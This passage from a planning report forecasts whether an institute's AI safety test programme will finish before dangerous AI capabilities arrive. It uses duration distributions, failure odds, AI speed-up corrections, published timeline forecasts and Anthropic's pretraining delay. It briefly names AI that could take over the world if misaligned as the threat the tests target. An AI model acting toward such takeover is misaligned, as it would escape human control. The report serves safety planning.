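Setting aside failure for now, the lognormal curve gives a 31% chance that the programme is unfinished at month 36. If it is, it has a 50% chance of finishing by month 44 and an 80% chance by month 54, so these are the new P50 and P80. The programme is then 12 months late and probably needs at least another eight.

How the forecast changes after that depends heavily on the tail of the distribution. The table compares the lognormal with a bell curve that has the same P50 and P80, and with the Pareto tail that Flyvbjerg's team fitted to IT schedules (α = 2.3). The Pareto column starts at month 48, when the programme has taken twice as long as planned.

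| Still unfinished at | Expected further time, bell curve | Lognormal | Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| month 48 | 6 months | 11 months | 37 months |
| month 60 | 5 months | 11 months | 46 months |
| month 72 | 4 months | 11 months | 55 months |

If project durations follow a bell curve, very long ones are so rare that a project still running at month 72 must be nearly done. If they follow a lognormal distribution, each extra year of work does not shorten the expected remaining time. With a Pareto tail, the expected remaining time grows as the project continues. *The longer it has taken, the longer it will take* (2015) makes this last point about late projects in general.

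At month 48, half the remaining projects on the Pareto curve finish within another 17 months, well under the average of 37. Even 17 months is longer than the averages on the other two curves, and the institute can't tell which curve is right from its own programme alone. A manager asked for a new date at month 48 should give a range and explain that it depends on which curve is used.

Lateness is also evidence of failure. If a quarter of such programmes never succeed, but nobody can tell which ones in advance, the chance that this one is among them at month 36 is

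0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 0.31) ≈ 52%

By month 48, it is about 75%. These figures assume that hopeless programmes keep running. If sponsors usually cancel them early, a programme that is still funded at month 36 is less likely to be hopeless.

The forecast should use completed work as well as elapsed time. An institute that has published four of its five tests is in a much better position than one that has published none, even if both are equally late. This is another reason to publish tests one at a time.

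### Allowing for help from AI

Most of the projects in the reference classes finished before AI agents could do much of the work. A planner should correct for this, but only on the share of the work that AI speeds up. Suppose that 40% of the institute's work is coding and data analysis, and that AI makes this part twice as fast (both illustrative). The whole job then takes this fraction of its original time:

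0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8

For a programme that succeeds, P50 moves from month 30 to month 24 and P80 from month 41 to month 33. When the 25% chance of failure is included, P50 moves from month 35 to month 28, and there is still no P80. The chance of finishing within the planned 24 months rises from 22% to 38%.

This correction can overstate the saving because it assumes that AI shortens the delays as well as the planned work. If the delays all come from finding evaluators and agreeing on passing marks, AI saves only half of the 9.6 months planned for coding and analysis. A successful programme's P50 is then month 25 instead of 24, and its P80 is month 37 instead of 33. If the institute's 24-month plan already assumed AI help, the correction would count the same saving twice, so the institute should skip it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues warn that any adjustment to the record can bring back the original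 optimism, and say planners should adjust it only on strong evidence.

### Will the tests be ready in time?

The tests are most useful if they are ready before a model has the capabilities they are meant to detect. The date a model will reach those capabilities is even more uncertain than the finish date. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought earlier in 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates when there will be AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the pace of science and technology. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

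The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects major advances much sooner. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that AI would probably become able to replace a leading company's human researchers during 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. The different forecasting methods it used put this milestone anywhere from February 2027 to mid-2028. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

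These forecasts can also change quickly. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given the first milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved his median for a different milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. A planner should therefore test a programme against more than one arrival date.

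The institute tries two illustrative lognormal curves for when the capability will arrive. The early curve has a median of month 12 and a spread of 0.5. It gives about a 56% chance of arrival by the end of 2027, which is within the group's range for white-collar work. The late curve has a median of month 48 and a spread of 1.0, which is slightly narrower than the lower half of Ord's forecast implies.

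If the two dates are independent, the chance that the institute finishes first is

(1 − q) × Φ( ln(c/m) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) )

Here m is the median finish for a successful programme, c is the median arrival of the capability, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their spreads. Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its centre. For the late curve, ln(48/23.8) is 0.70 and the square root is 1.07. Their ratio is 0.65, Φ(0.65) is 0.74, and multiplying that by 0.75 gives about 56%. The same calculation for the early curve gives about 10%.

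Comparing only the two medians would make the institute look much more likely to finish first in the late case than it is. The institute's overall P50 is month 28 and the capability's is month 48, 20 months later. But the capability could easily arrive early, the tests could be late, and there is a 25% chance that the institute never finishes. For the institute to have even a 50% chance of finishing first, the capability's median would have to be about month 38, ten months after the institute's P50. If the capability's median were month 30, two months after the institute's P50, that chance would be only 44%.

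The two dates may also depend on each other, because better AI would help the institute but also bring the capability sooner. When the dates move together, the one expected first is more likely to come first. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms, the institute's chance of finishing first rises from 56% to 59% in the late case but falls from 10% to 5% in the early case.

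### Moving the second date

Developers can also give safety work more time by slowing capabilities progress. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the improvement of AI models so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers build AIs above a given level of capability.

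On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training the next generation, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

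The effect on dangerous capabilities is probably much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports a median delay of only two to three days from the AI Futures Project's model, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues. Delaying the institute's early capability date by three days raises its chance of finishing first from 10.5% to 10.7%.

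Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things, so both could be right. A six-week delay may take away a good part of Anthropic's lead over a rival without much changing when the industry reaches a dangerous capability. A safety team inside Anthropic whose deadline is the company's next model could gain the full six weeks, while an institute preparing for whichever company reaches that capability first gains only days.

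Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the delay changed Anthropic's plans. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might be using the time to put other newly pretrained models through later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Amodei's statement is evidence against this, but he didn't publish the original schedule.

Requiring companies to wait a set time before using a new model to develop more capable ones could have a larger effect. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that keeping it throughout the period of rapid automation would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests that legislators require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the same milestone by three and a half to five months if the rule began in January 2027 and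 covered every incremental improvement. The institute's chance in the early case would then rise from 10% to between 19% and 22%.

Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. If he is right about the time needed, a delay of a few months would help a 24-month testing programme but would not solve the larger research problem.

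### Which assumptions matter most?

The table shows the effect of changing one part of the forecast at a time. The starting case has a median ratio of 1.24, a spread of 0.39, a 25% chance of failure, and AI that doubles the speed of 40% of the work. All the changes are illustrative except the British IT figures, which come from UK government data.

| Change to the starting case | P50 | P80 | Chance of finishing first, early capability | Chance of finishing first, late capability |
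|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | month 28 | none | 10% | 56% |
| No correction for overruns (median ratio 1.0) | month 23 | none | 17% | 60% |
| Median ratio 1.70 | month 39 | none | 4% | 48% |
| British IT projects (ratio 1.51, spread 0.55) | month 37 | none | 9% | 50% |
| 10% chance of failure | month 25 | month 38 | 13% | 67% |
| 40% chance of failure | month 35 | none | 8% | 45% |
| No help from AI | month 35 | none | 6% | 50% |
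| AI does 40% of the work ten times as fast | month 23 | none | 17% | 60% |
| AI does 80% of the work twice as fast | month 21 | none | 20% | 62% |
| Capability arrives four months later | month 28 | none | 20% | 57% |
| Fewer tests, planned to take 8 months | month 9 | none | 56% | 71% |

If the capability arrives late, reducing the chance of failure helps more than working faster on the same plan. Finding more work that AI can do also helps slightly more than making AI much faster at the work it already does.

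If the capability arrives early, the full 24-month programme has at most about a 20% chance of finishing first, by any estimate in the table. The institute would do better to build one or two of its most important tests in eight months, announce the smaller scope, and add the other tests later.
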